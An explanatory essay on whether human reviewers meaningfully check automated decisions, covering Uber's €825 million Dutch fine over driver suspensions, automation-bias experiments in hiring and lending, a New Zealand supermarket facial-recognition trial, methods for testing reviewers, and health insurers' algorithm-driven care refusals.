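Drivers with deactivated accounts could not accept rides, so they earned nothing from Uber unless it restored their access. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that Uber had given no warning. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that neither Uber nor the authority published the full decision when the fine was announced. Outsiders therefore could not check the rating threshold, the usual length of a suspension or the wording of the notices.

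### Six years from complaint to fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the CNIL on behalf of 171 drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority took the lead because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

The complaint covered several issues, which the authority dealt with separately. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States. It addressed the automated decisions last. Uber is still contesting both earlier fines, according to Ravia and Hammer (2026) in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*.

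The 2026 fine covers a breach of Article 22 and a breach of Article 13, which requires companies to tell people how they use their data. Both appear in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators. The public summaries do not divide the fine between the two breaches.

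The maximum fine by law is 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum is €1.78 billion. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of turnover, or 46 per cent of the maximum.

On 8 October 2026 the Board reported that Uber had appealed and that no court had given a final ruling. The fine may well be reduced. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under challenge. The drivers don't receive the money from the fine, but PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

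### Uber's defence

Uber calls the fine disproportionate. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company says the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". It adds that it now provides human reviews, safeguards and a chance to appeal. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

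Uber also told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It said it had never automated a permanent deactivation over ratings, which contradicts the authority. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports a weaker claim, that Uber "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would suggest it once did. But DutchNews is paraphrasing, so the difference may be the reporter's. Uber's logs ought to settle the matter on appeal, since they should show whether a person made each decision and when.

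Uber's description of its current practice is also disputed outside Europe. In April 2026, Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 app-based workers, sued Uber in San Francisco, alleging that the company ignores a California requirement to give deactivated drivers an appeals process (Wallace, 2026, in *USA*).

Uber argues that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, the Dutch authority's announcement of its 2023 fine, says that about 120,000 people drove for Uber in Europe at the time of those infringements. On these figures, about one driver in a thousand lost an account over ratings that year. But the count covers only one year out of five, and that year fell during the pandemic. It also excludes drivers whom the software suspended on suspicion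 of fraud, and neither side has published that number.

The figure also makes it hard for Uber to argue that it had too many of these cases for people to read. A reviewer spending an hour on each of the 126 cases would have finished in about three weeks.

### The fraud team in Kraków

Uber had already tried to prove in court that people reviewed its permanent deactivations for fraud. It had sent four drivers messages saying that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the messages specified what the driver had done, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati.

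Uber told the court that software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and passed its signals to a risk team in Kraków. Internal protocols required the team to consider facts beyond the software's output. Two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, as the law firm De Clercq explains.

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's process as meaningful human review. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, notes that under Dutch civil procedure a court can treat one party's statement as established if the other side does not contest it. That rule disadvantages drivers, who cannot know what happens in Uber's Kraków office.

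The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team based its decision on a conversation with a suspended driver.

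The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and he did not dispute this. The court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

The court found that Uber had failed to show that the work of the employees in Kraków was more than symbolic. It did not establish that they never opened a file. Judging by what the court found missing, examples of drivers who had kept their accounts after a conversation would have helped Uber most. Uber could also have produced the case files, showing when each employee opened the case, which sources they checked besides ERAF and why they reached their conclusions. An override rate would have been useful too, because it would have been hard to call the team's work symbolic if it had cleared, for example, 300 of every 1,000 drivers whom the software flagged.

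The files would also have shown whether the two employees worked independently. Suppose each employee wrongly confirms one in ten flags on innocent drivers. If they judge separately and their mistakes are unrelated, one in a hundred flagged innocent drivers loses their account. The rate rises to one in ten if the second employee simply agrees with the first, so requiring both to agree gives drivers no extra protection.

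The finding also determined which drivers could demand an explanation, because the court read the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic as covering only solely automated decisions. The three drivers whom nobody had contacted had this right, but the one Uber had interviewed did not. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the Austrian regulator's approach, which has included granting such a request for a decision that was not fully automated.

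Uber had argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The court accepted that some details could stay secret but ruled that Uber could not refuse to explain altogether. A company must disclose the factors it considered and their overall weight, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons.

In a linked case on the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose how it used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles in allocating work and fares, according to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Drivers may never notice a flag of this kind.

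In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the explanation they had won the right to, and that it owed them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union behind the case, Uber had supplied more information only about its human review and had said nothing about the profiling or the logic of the automated part.

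The rulings concern permanent deactivations for fraud, in which Uber said that people took part. The 2026 fine concerns automatic suspensions and deactivations over ratings, in which the authority found no human involvement. The rulings therefore don't show that the authority is right about ratings, although they do show that Uber has previously failed to back up a claim of human review.

### What a passenger's rating measures

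Passengers rate drivers, and Uber uses the average rating to make decisions about them. A rating may reflect the driving, but also the price, the traffic, the smell of the car or the driver's accent. Ratings shouldn't be ignored, because they can pick up things that no sensor records, such as rudeness or harassment. A low average is a good reason to look into a driver's work, but it is much weaker as proof of what is wrong with it.

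Ratings also influence how drivers work. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber's drivers were employees, referring to "modern employer authority" (*ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:5029*). Eurofound, an EU research agency, lists the disciplining effect of the rating system among the court's reasons. The drivers lost their employee status in January 2026, when the Court of Appeal held that they were independent contractors (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026, *The EU Platform Work Directive*). Whatever the drivers' legal status, passengers do some of a supervisor's work when they rate them, and they don't have to give reasons or hear the driver's side.

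Some drivers have low averages because of bad luck. In an invented example, 92 per cent of a driver's passengers give him five stars and the other 8 per cent give him one, so his long-run average is 4.68. The company deactivates anyone whose last 100 ratings average less than 4.6, which for him means at least 11 one-star ratings. At any given time, he has about an 18 per cent probability of being below the threshold by chance. If the company uses the last 500 ratings instead, the probability falls to about 5 per cent.

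Waiting until ratings are persistently low therefore protects drivers from bad luck, but not from prejudice. If another 3 per cent of passengers give this driver one star because of his accent, his long-run average falls to 4.56, and collecting more ratings only makes his deactivation more certain. Temporary deactivation doesn't help him either, because he can't earn better ratings while he is off the app.

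Drivers also have difficulty answering a rating. In 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to give drivers their individual ratings, but only in anonymous form, according to a news report reposted by DP Tribune. Anonymity is justified because a driver may know where an unhappy passenger lives. But a driver who can't tell which trip a one-star rating refers to can't explain, for example, that a road was closed that evening.

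Uber holds both the ratings and the trip records, so a reviewer there could investigate why a driver's ratings are low. She could look for low ratings that follow a traffic jam or a price surge, compare complaints about dangerous driving with data on the car's movement, and ask the driver about particular incidents without naming the passenger. If she confirmed only that the average was below the threshold, she would just be repeating the automatic check.

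### Suspending first and reviewing later

Some people think the authority has exaggerated the harm. Daring Fireball's *Dutch Regulator Fines Uber $1 Billion Suspending Dishonest Drivers* (2026), a blog post, mocks Verdier for talking as if the software were HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The headline calls the drivers dishonest, but a review would have been needed to find out whether they were. Still, there is a serious argument for suspending drivers before a review, because a driver who is cheating passengers could otherwise carry on while his case waits.

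The strength of that argument depends on what could happen during the wait. If a passenger reports an assault, even an hour's delay matters, and I doubt many drivers would object to an immediate suspension followed by a quick review.

Uber has less reason to act immediately over a padded fare. It costs the passenger a few euros, which Uber can refund, and Uber could hold back the disputed fare while the driver keeps working. Low ratings give Uber the least reason to hurry, because a persistently low average builds up over many trips, leaving plenty of time for someone to read the file before Uber deactivates the driver.

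Uber can restore a suspended driver's account, but the driver has still lost income. If he usually earns €150 a day and waits three days for a review, he loses €450 to a false positive, probably far more than the detour was worth. Uber says that its suspensions were usually brief, but the reported statements don't include a typical length.

A defensible version of the suspension would immediately tell the driver which trip raised the flag and let him respond. It would expire after a fixed number of hours unless a person had confirmed it, so that the company rather than the driver would bear the consequences of a shortage of reviewers. If the flag was wrong, the company would pay for the lost time. Uber could then use the suspension to have the conversation that the Court of Appeal found no evidence of in 2023.

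Even that might not satisfy the regulator, which applied Article 22 to temporary as well as permanent suspensions. Verdier said "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being". The Platform Work Directive also requires a human to decide. In an emergency, a platform could meet that requirement by keeping someone on duty to approve suspensions within minutes. For suspected detours, it would be simpler to hold the fare and let the driver keep working until someone has heard his explanation.

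## Tests of whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Uber lost to three of its drivers in 2023 because it could not show that its fraud team influenced the decisions. But even a company with complete records of its reviewers' work may not know whether they notice when the software is wrong. To find out, someone has to show reviewers wrong or biased output and compare their decisions with the ones they make without it. Researchers have run such experiments in hiring and lending, and the supermarket trial in New Zealand was a rougher test under working conditions.

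### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can lead to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may act on a wrong flag because the system raised it, or overlook a real problem because the system raised no flag. A reviewer who reads only flagged cases will rarely be in a position to make the second mistake.

Agreeing with the machine does not by itself show automation bias. If a system is right in 95 per cent of cases, a reviewer who accepts 95 per cent of its output may have rejected all of its errors, or she may have rejected only correct output and let every error through. The only way to tell is to check her decisions on cases where the right answer is known.

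People can also reject a machine's advice when they would have done better to follow it, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An employer needs to know whether its reviewers trust the machine too much or too little before it trains them, because a warning not to trust the machine could reduce overreliance but worsen algorithm aversion.

### Professionals who overruled fair and unfair advice

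The larger of the two main experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

To get applicants whose real performance they knew, the researchers recruited 528 members of the public, who spent five minutes adding up numbers and then decided how much of a loan to repay. They trained models on these results to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

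Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. They earned more if they picked someone who had added well or repaid more. Those with a model knew which kind they had, because they were told in the instructions that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

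Despite that warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely, choosing the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time even when the two applicants' grades differed by two levels. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, so the authors attribute the professionals' choices to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

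Even so, the advice changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With a generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. Their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one.

This result counts against treating a high override rate as a sign of good review. These reviewers went against the advice in roughly 45 per cent of the cases with the widest gap in grades, yet the generic model still made their choices more discriminatory.

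In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right. The experiment is limited because participants earned only about €4 to €6 on average from their choices, and because skill at sums is a weak measure of how good an employee someone would be. Staff at a real bank might follow the software far more often, or less often.

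### Screeners who copied a biased adviser

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington found much closer adherence. They had 528 people in the United States screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants saw a job description and five candidates. Two were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four matched for quality. The fifth lacked the qualifications. Participants had four minutes to choose three people for interview. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

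Participants received no AI recommendations in the first round. In the other three, they saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. To set a realistic level for the moderate bias, the researchers ran CVs through three language models and copied the rate at which those models preferred White men. They also reversed the bias to see whether people would follow it in the other direction. The table gives their estimates for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

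| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White men | How often participants favoured White men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White men | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White men | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White men | 0% | 9% |

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports no significant difference between participants' choices and the AI's advice when the bias was moderate. Lead author Kyra Wilson says that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". This understates the problem, because when the AI recommended every White candidate and nobody else, or the reverse, participants still followed it in about 90 per cent of choices for well-paid jobs and about 85 per cent for low-paid ones.

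Participants' opinions of the advice did not reliably show how much it influenced them. Those who called it poor were still 44.6 per cent less likely to favour White men for well-paid jobs after advice severely biased against these men. Those who said the advice had not been important to them changed their choices by 4 per cent on average when severe bias matched racial stereotypes, and by 49.3 per cent when it contradicted them.

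The team also tried a test of unconscious racial associations, like those used in workplace bias training. Taking it before the screening seemed to increase the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by about 13 per cent. None of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is a weak basis for buying such training.

Several differences between the studies may explain why the Washington participants followed the advice so much more closely than the JRC's professionals did. The Washington candidates were equally good, so the advice could act as a tie-breaker, and a screener could not have detected a mistake from the CVs in any one round. The bias appeared only across many rounds, just as the parcel company's timing error appears only when someone checks more than one courier's file. The JRC's professionals saw applicants who differed, had already stated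 their own preferences and knew whether the model used gender and nationality. Neither team varied these conditions separately, so any explanation is partly a guess.

The Washington participants came from an online panel, and most were not experienced recruiters. Trained recruiters might do better, although prior hiring experience did not help predict who resisted the AI's advice. Participants were also inattentive at times, choosing the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15 per cent). The researchers excluded those rounds, but when an employer's reviewers are inattentive, their decisions still take effect.

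Language models can also make people too confident. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about software security, cites a controlled study in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. If people who review flags react the same way, their confidence will be a poor guide to their accuracy.

### Two employees and a photograph

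Foodstuffs North Island tried facial recognition on real shoppers and required two employees to confirm each match. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* describes the trial's privacy safeguards as a key factor in its finding that the trial was lawful.

The shops averaged about 70 alerts each over seven months, or one every three days. Staff approached the person after about half of the alerts, according to RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster. A backlog therefore probably did not cause the errors, though staff may still have had to decide quickly while the shopper walked around.

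Staff left 534 of the 1,742 alerts unconfirmed and approached the wrong person in nine cases. They caught at most 98 per cent of the false matches, an upper limit much higher than either experiment would suggest. It assumes that all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false matches that staff caught, and that they missed only the nine. Some alerts may instead have gone unconfirmed because the shopper had already left, or because of the poor record-keeping that Sagen criticises. The nine are also only the mistakes that came to light. If a wrongly matched shopper left without arguing, the shop may have counted the alert as confirmed.

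RNZ (2025) reports that human error accounted for all nine. The inquiry's full report, as Sagen cites it, shows that human error covers several problems. In some of the failed checks, staff approached a shopper before two employees had verified the match. In others, they discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person. An employee who skips the second check can still have the right person, which may be why the estimate of failed checks, up to 13, is higher than the number of misidentified shoppers.

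The inquiry also named poor watchlist photographs as one of four factors in a serious misidentification, and said Foodstuffs should have checked for low-quality images before the trial began. A second employee adds little protection if both compare the shopper with the same blurred photograph, because the failure began when someone put that photograph on the list.

Staff wrongly removed a woman from a supermarket in Rotorua, and in December 2024 she took her case to New Zealand's Human Rights Review Tribunal, claiming that the technology was discriminatory.

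Nobody knows whether the errors fell more heavily on Māori and Pacific shoppers. While the trial results were still under review, Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* reported that the company had gathered no evidence on racial discrimination. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) acknowledges that the technology lacks training data for New Zealand's population and may still be biased, and it requires human checks to reduce that risk. The Washington results give some reason to doubt that such checks work. Although matching faces differs from screening CVs, reviewers in both tasks see one case at a time, while bias appears in the totals. To find out whether staff corrected the software's bias or passed it on, Foodstuffs would need to compare error rates across ethnic groups before and after the human check.

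The Commissioner's approval was limited. Warner's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the Office called its finding "not a green light" for the grocery or wider retail sector. Foodstuffs has nevertheless kept the system. According to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the threshold is now 93 per cent, half a point above the Commissioner's recommendation. Two employees must also check each new watchlist entry, including the photograph's quality. People already on a watchlist stay on it until their enrolment period ends, so some poor photographs may still be in use.

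The false alerts that remain at the higher threshold will tend to involve people the software rates as very similar, and staff may also find them hard to tell apart. Staff could therefore catch a smaller share of the errors, even though there are fewer of them.

An auditor would have trouble measuring that share. The system deletes the shopper's image at midnight, for good privacy reasons, and sends head office a record of the alert without the image. Unless the shop has kept footage from its separate CCTV system, nobody can later check whether a confirmed match was the right person.

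The independent evaluator estimated that the trial reduced serious harm in the trial shops by 16 per cent, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. The 2026 assessment puts the reduction at 13 per cent from the start of the trial to July 2026, with about 369 serious incidents avoided. Sagen objects that the comparison shops stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluator had to rely on changes over time. The evaluator also thought the technology most likely makes false approaches more common, because staff approach more people. None of these figures isolates the effect of the two-person check, since every shop with the cameras was supposed to use it.

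### Whether a human check excuses a flawed system

Ben Green, a University of Michigan scholar, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee them effectively. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency that could not defend an algorithm on its record can promise that a person will check it, then blame that person if the algorithm causes harm. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

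*Humanwashing* makes a similar charge about the way companies and commentators describe AI. Its title is modelled on "greenwashing", and it objects that "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without telling anyone what the human does. The paper argues that the phrase suits control engineering because, in a real control loop, sensors report what happened and the controller adjusts. Decisions about people usually lack this feedback. A recruiter who rejects a good candidate does not normally hear how well that candidate did elsewhere, and the JRC's professionals complained about this lack of feedback.

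The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role. *Humanwashing* points out that this gave companies an incentive to say a person was in the loop without explaining further. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the Washington researchers argue that current rules calling for humans in the loop fall short.

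Green's argument only partly fits the New Zealand case. The Commissioner relied on human checks to reduce racial bias without evidence that they work. But the trial produced an estimate of the system's benefits and a count of its known mistakes, which is more than most businesses publish about their flags.

There is also evidence that people can improve on a machine. *Humanwashing* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Measured this way, working together led to losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. It also tended to produce gains where the AI did not outperform people and losses where it did. A pair that fell short of its better member could still have beaten the other.

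This suggests that a reviewer needs some advantage over the machine. The JRC's professionals had no more information than the models, which the researchers deliberately limited to facts the professionals could also see. The Washington screeners had only the CVs and the job description. Both experiments therefore tested reviewers who saw the same file as the machine. They provide little evidence about a reviewer who phones the customer, checks the courier's scan or hears that a passenger asked for the detour.

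Professionals in the JRC study thought they were better than software at assessing an applicant's particular situation. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. These are opinions and analysis rather than measured results, and people often overrate their own judgement. A better test would let half of the reviewers contact the flagged party, give the other half only the file, and compare the two groups' errors.

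Until someone runs that test, Green seems right that a company relying on human review to justify its system should have to show that the review works. This is especially important if the reviewer has only the information the machine had. But he does not show that review must fail when the flagged party can supply new facts.

### The override-rate test

A company can start by comparing how often its reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is wrong. To find the machine's error rate, it has to investigate a random sample of cases without relying on the original record.

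Suppose the machine gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong (5 per cent) and reviewers override 10 of its decisions (1 per cent). Even if all ten overrides are right, 40 errors remain. If only five are right, 45 errors remain and the reviewers add five more by overriding correct decisions, so the total is 50, the same as with no review.

In general, if N is the number of cases, e the machine's error rate and o the override rate:

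Errors that pass ≥ N × (e − o)

The test can show that review is poor, but not that it is good. If reviewers override more often than the machine errs, the calculated minimum number of missed errors is zero or below, which is uninformative. A high override rate can also still be too low. About 91 per cent of the payment company's 10,980 flags were wrong, so its reviewers could clear half the flags and still leave at least 4,500 honest customers flagged.

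The result also depends on how accurate the estimate of the machine's error rate is. If an audit of 200 cases finds ten errors, the best estimate is 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 2.4 and 9 per cent. If reviewers override 1 per cent of cases, the minimum number of errors they pass in 1,000 cases would then be between 14 and 80. A low override rate also doesn't show whether reviewers miss errors or notice them but are afraid to object, a distinction that matters in the health insurance cases.

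### Seeded cases

To make seeded cases, a company can take closed cases whose right answers it has established and attach wrong machine output to some of them. It has to give others correct output, because otherwise a reviewer who overrode everything would get a perfect score. It also has to intercept the results before they affect a real person.

Suppose the reviewers in the example above catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, a miss rate of 30 per cent. At that rate they would miss about 15 of the machine's 50 real errors, but the override rate shows that they missed at least 40. The reviewers are evidently worse at catching the machine's own errors than the ones the company planted.

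Ghanem proposes a measure of this problem called the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = miss rate on the machine's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently seeded errors

Here the ratio is at least 80 divided by 30, or about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated to the machine's, and a higher ratio means the reviewers and the machine tend to fail on the same cases. Ghanem developed the measure for AI systems that write and check software, but the same calculation can be used for people.

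The same idea can be written as a sum, in which the covariance measures how far the machine and the reviewers fail together:

Share of cases with an error that passes = (machine's error rate × reviewers' miss rate) + covariance

If 40 errors pass in 1,000 cases, the rate is 0.04, or (0.05 × 0.30) + 0.025. The overlap accounts for 25 of those 40 errors, so a company that published only its reviewers' 70 per cent score on seeded cases would make its review look much better than it is.

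Reviewers are likely to make some of the same errors as the machine even if they never see its output, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI model may not solve this. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable.

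A high ratio may also arise because the planted errors were too easy or because the reviewers had learned to recognise a test. Planted errors cover only the kinds of error that someone has thought of. The parcel company would not plant a case about loading delays unless it already knew that its clock started too early.

### Judgement before the machine's answer

In the third method, the reviewer records her own judgement, sees the machine's output and then makes a final decision. Ghanem notes that someone who reads the machine's verdict first no longer has an independent view of the case. The Washington team used a related design, in which each participant completed the first round without advice.

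Suppose a reviewer works through 100 cases in which the machine is wrong. She gets 70 right on her own, but after seeing the machine's output she sticks with only 40 of those answers. The 30 correct answers she abandoned directly measure automation bias. She got the other 30 cases wrong before seeing the output, so a warning about automation bias would not help with those. She may need better training or more information instead.

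This takes more time, so a company may be able to do it only for a sample of cases. It also works badly in an ordinary queue of flags, because the reviewer knows before she opens a file that the system flagged it. The company can solve this by mixing in cases that the system did not flag. Even then, she may enter a careless first answer if she knows she can change it. Her first answer can also reflect her own prejudices, as the choices of the JRC's unaided professionals did.

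Reviewers are also harder to test in businesses with few flags. A Foodstuffs shop, with one alert every three days, would need years to collect enough false matches to judge how well its staff catch them. It could test staff sooner with photographs of people who look alike, though a test in a quiet office would not reproduce the pressure of a shop floor.

Scores from these tests can help reviewers as well as auditors. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Showing reviewers which seeded errors they missed would give them some of the feedback that the JRC's professionals wanted. If the employer also bases bonuses on the scores, it should count wrong overrides as well as missed errors, or reviewers will have a reason to override anything doubtful.

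## Health insurers whose reviewers were held to the algorithm

A reviewer who notices an error may still let it through if correcting it would count against her. Former staff of a UnitedHealth subsidiary say this happened to them, because they had targets for keeping the length of patients' care close to the software's forecast. At Cigna, another American insurer, doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal they signed. Both companies reject the accusations and are defending class actions.

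The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, and Medicare Advantage lets them get their cover from a private insurer instead. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer generally gains by paying for less care. Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get their approval before treatment. They can also stop paying for a nursing home while the patient is still in it.

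### How a forecast became an end date

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages patients' care after they leave hospital, for UnitedHealth and other insurers. Its tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. Ross and Herman (2023) described the tool in a series for the health news site STAT, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software finds similar patients in a database of 6 million and produces a report with the patient's likely needs, an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

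Because the estimate reflects an average, sicker patients will tend to need longer. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, also pointed out to STAT that some past patients left early because they could no longer pay or had poor insurance, and a model trained on their stays treats those departures as normal recoveries.

NaviHealth told case managers to mention the tentative discharge date at their first visit, raise it again a day or two before a refusal, and time their progress reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date forecast. The case manager then either pressed for more care or recommended that payment stop, and one of naviHealth's doctors decided.

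An algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, aged 85, would need 16.6 days of care for a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, a naviHealth client called Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a judge called the decision "at best, speculative", but by then she had spent her life savings.

### A target for agreeing with the software

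According to the documents STAT obtained, naviHealth's 2022 target for case managers was to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days forecast. In 2023 it cut this to 1 per cent. The company added up the days across all of a manager's patients, so under the 1 per cent target, ten patients allotted a total of 100 days by the software could stay a total of 101.

That leaves little room for a patient with complications. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient with a forecast stay of 13.2 days who was due to receive intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. Those 16 days would use up the whole allowance on 1,600 forecast days, or about 94 patients at 17 days each. The case manager could offset them only if other patients left earlier than forecast.

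Careful staff would have risked missing the target even if the forecast had been right on average. Suppose patients need 17 days on average, with a standard deviation of 8 days, and a case manager handles 200 patients a year. If she lets every patient stay exactly as long as necessary, she still has about a 38 per cent chance of missing the target through bad luck.

Amber Lynch, a former case manager, told STAT that naviHealth fired her for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. NaviHealth replied that the target was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures, and was never applied to an individual patient's care. UnitedHealth said that naviHealth does not use a tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so, and that medical directors make all adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria.

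A doctor may well have signed every refusal, as UnitedHealth says, but the target could still have influenced what the doctor received. The case manager, who spoke to the patient and assembled the records, had most of the information, but the doctor had the authority to decide. In 2021 staff complained that one doctor kept rejecting their recommendations for more care. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth told STAT that it was unaware of the complaint and that it trains its doctors to read every document. If the supervisor was right, nobody in those cases had both the information and the authority that meaningful review requires.

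Refusals also rose after naviHealth took over. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority party's staff, found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 1.4 per cent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6 per cent in 2022, naviHealth's first full year in charge of them. This is weak evidence about nH Predict, because UnitedHealthcare says the tool never decided admissions, and the company was introducing other automation at the time. The report calls the figures troubling whether software or people produced them.

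### The Lokken lawsuit

The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota in 2023. The judge dismissed several of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare had stated in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the plaintiffs can argue that it broke a promise of human review.

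UnitedHealth asked for discovery to begin with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on the tool's purpose and design, though not its source code. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations on care after a hospital stay, and of what its internal AI Review Board said about the tool. These records should show whether the target was one measure among several or the one people lost their jobs for missing.

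The court has deferred the main factual dispute, which is whether the tool was used to make coverage decisions. Under its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares the treatment on a bill with the diagnosis and picks out combinations that Cigna does not cover. A doctor then signs the refusal. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

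The doctors may have reviewed some cases more carefully than the average suggests. If they spent 20 seconds on one case in 20 and a fifth of a second on each of the others, the average would still be about 1.2 seconds. But if a proper review takes at least a minute, at most one case in 50 can have had one. Spending a minute on each of the 300,000 cases would take 5,000 hours instead of 100, which would occupy about 15 full-time doctors for the two months.

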